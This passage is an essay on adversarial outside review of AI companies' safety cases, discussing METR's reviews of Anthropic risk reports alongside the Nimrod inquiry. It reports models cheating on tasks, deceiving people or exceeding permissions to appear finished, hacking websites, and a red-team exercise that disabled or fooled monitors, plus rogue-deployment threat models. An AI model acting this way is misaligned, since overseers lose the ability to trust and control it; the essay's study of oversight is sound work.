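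Anthropic had the stronger case in some of these exchanges and METR in others, so a reader who applied Goldman's standard could not declare either side the winner. The record still shows which parts of the argument held up under criticism. Anthropic's weakest claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned aims from the company's tests. METR described its own view of this as "uncertain". It knew of some milder misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and thought there might be more. METR had also found 19 runs on its own tasks in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the model's predecessor, though it had searched for cheating slightly differently in the two cases.

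Anthropic had published a worryingly high score for Opus 4.6 on a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In one of its private answers to METR, the company said that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the company's other experiments.

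METR reviewed both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's report, and recommended that people read its review of the original. It later did the same with the staff survey. The revised report is a better source on the model because it contains fewer mistakes, but the original is more useful for judging how far to trust the people who wrote it, because it shows what they had overlooked before anybody challenged them. If a company publishes only the final version, its staff get credit for the reviewer's work.

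### Letting the reviewer choose the question

A reviewer who only assesses a company's argument lets the company choose the question. For its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR chose the question itself. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and explained how staff used and monitored them.

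METR's *Progress Report* (2026) groups its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It found that agents could finish software projects that would take a person days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain lasting power. The companies' monitoring caught many bad actions, but its quality varied and it could be fooled or switched off.

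METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. This is close to the crux that the Forecasting Research Institute's participants had identified, except that the agents failed the part about avoiding shutdown. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

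The finding about monitors came partly from an attack. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, acted as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher had planned this in private notes. If the monitors could have read those notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same. Nobody could have learned this by reading Anthropic's description of its monitoring.

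The freedom had limits. METR let any company withdraw privately, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company did. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main conclusions. These choices are reasonable for a pilot, but they make the absence of a criticism poor evidence that METR had none.

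### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, came out without a full outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but had not. He read the report himself and raised his own objections. One of Anthropic's arguments was that its automated monitoring would have shown if its models were seriously out of control. thezvi replied that the company's models had had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in an evaluation, with three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed, he said, only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

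He also questioned a list of eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that each was unlikely or that its safeguards would probably deal with it. thezvi objected that a company can prepare for any eight dangers it has written down, so its success with those is little evidence that it could handle a ninth. Both are good objections, and he needed no special access to make them. But nobody at Anthropic had to reply, so his readers can't tell from the company's silence whether it has an answer.

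METR later examined two parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" because they had only the company's internal version of the report. A second METR team spent about 11 weeks on the part about automated research, using internal data and staff interviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low but says, contrary to Anthropic's judgement, that those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold of a doubled pace of progress.

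METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up below a factor of 2, but the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private text.

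The estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but nobody can measure the pace of research that finely. If the true figure were equally likely to lie above or below the estimate, the chance that it exceeded 2 would be nearly half. Someone who shared Anthropic's suspicion that the estimate was too high would put the chance lower, but it would still not be negligible. Readers of the public version learned that the estimate was below 2, but not how close it was. The company's earlier staff survey had the same kind of gap, between "below 50%" and "very unlikely".

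METR separately estimated that the pace had about doubled by October, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team did not expect much acceleration when it began, which is some reason to think the evidence changed its mind. The post also quotes METR's admission that its view of what might slow progress changed several times as more detailed information arrived. A reviewer who had stopped after three weeks might have published one of the earlier views.

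The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The company's progress had only about doubled. Both could be true, since a person can write code 12 times as fast and still wait a week for an experiment to finish. But a reviewer who relied on the staff's impressions would have overestimated the company's pace.

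METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during a pilot review that summer, CNA reports. METR's embedded team did not conduct this review, but the findings show what that kind of access can reveal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR publicly. ETV Bharat quotes him as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Until then, outsiders had METR's view of the threshold but no detailed reply from Anthropic.

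### The adviser who had not read the reports

An independent review can also do harm if people believe somebody has checked an argument when nobody has. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct, a danger that had been present in the design for decades.

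The Nimrod's safety case should have revealed the danger. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, drew it up for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and thought a careful one would have prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE presented its work as finished, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open.

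The ministry also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which should have caught this. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent someone without a proper briefing to the meeting where the ministry was to accept the safety case, and that person asked no searching questions. QinetiQ later signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

If there had been no adviser, officials at the ministry would at least have known that nobody outside BAE and their own team had examined the case. QinetiQ's signature led them to believe that somebody had. When an outside organisation endorses a company's argument, a reader should ask what it read, what objections it made and what happened to them. QinetiQ would have had almost nothing to show in answer to those questions. Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic's August report was also limited, but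 they said so at the top, so a reader can give it less weight.

Careful reviewers can also assume that something is safe because nothing has gone wrong. METR said that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are fair evidence about what the model could do, since some of its many users would probably have stumbled on a dramatic new ability, but they are much weaker evidence about a hidden aim that the model would act on only in rare circumstances. Similarly, the Nimrod's 30 years of flying had shown that fires were rare, but not that the duct was safe.

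### What an adversarial reviewer needs

QinetiQ's endorsement failed because nobody had spent time on the documents. Suppose one safety argument in five contains a fatal mistake, and a reviewer finds such mistakes 30% of the time when given two days and 80% of the time when given two months. If the two-day reviewer raises no serious objection, the chance of a fatal mistake falls from 20% to about 15%. If the two-month reviewer raises none, it falls to about 5%. Either way, the company can truthfully announce that an outside expert reviewed its argument and found no serious fault, so readers need to know how long the review took.

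The objections a reviewer can think of depend on the reviewer's access. An outsider who reads a risk report can notice that one claim does not follow from another, as thezvi did. But only someone who could question Anthropic about its training found out that the pressure on the model's reasoning might not have been negligible, and only someone with the private August report could see how close the estimate was to 2. In the debate experiments, too, judges did well when the debaters could quote from the source and a program confirmed the quotations. For a reviewer, the equivalent is seeing original records rather than a summary. METR could not always do this, and disclosed that it could not verify some of the figures Anthropic gave it in 2025 for the computing power behind Anthropic's models.

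A reviewer also needs to be free to choose what to attack. Suppose a company's argument depends on 20 claims, one of which is false, and the reviewer has time to examine five closely. Choosing at random gives a 25% chance of including the false one, and a reviewer who first skims all 20 for weaknesses should do better. If the company suspects where the problem is and picks the five itself, the chance may be close to zero. The reviewer may also want to examine something the company never mentioned, or to attack a safeguard instead of reading about it, as METR's researcher did with the monitors.

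Finally, the company's replies have to be on record. The record would give each objection's original wording, how much it mattered to the conclusion, what the company answered, and whether the reviewer then kept, weakened or withdrew the objection. If the answer is confidential, the reviewer can at least state that there was one and whether it was convincing, as METR did with its private correspondence about Opus 4.6. Later readers can then see which companies' staff had answers, without relying on how anyone performed in a meeting.

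People can use the same record to judge the reviewer. If a company easily answers most of a reviewer's serious objections, that reviewer deserves less attention next time. A reviewer who never withdraws an objection may be right every time, but may also be ignoring the company's answers.
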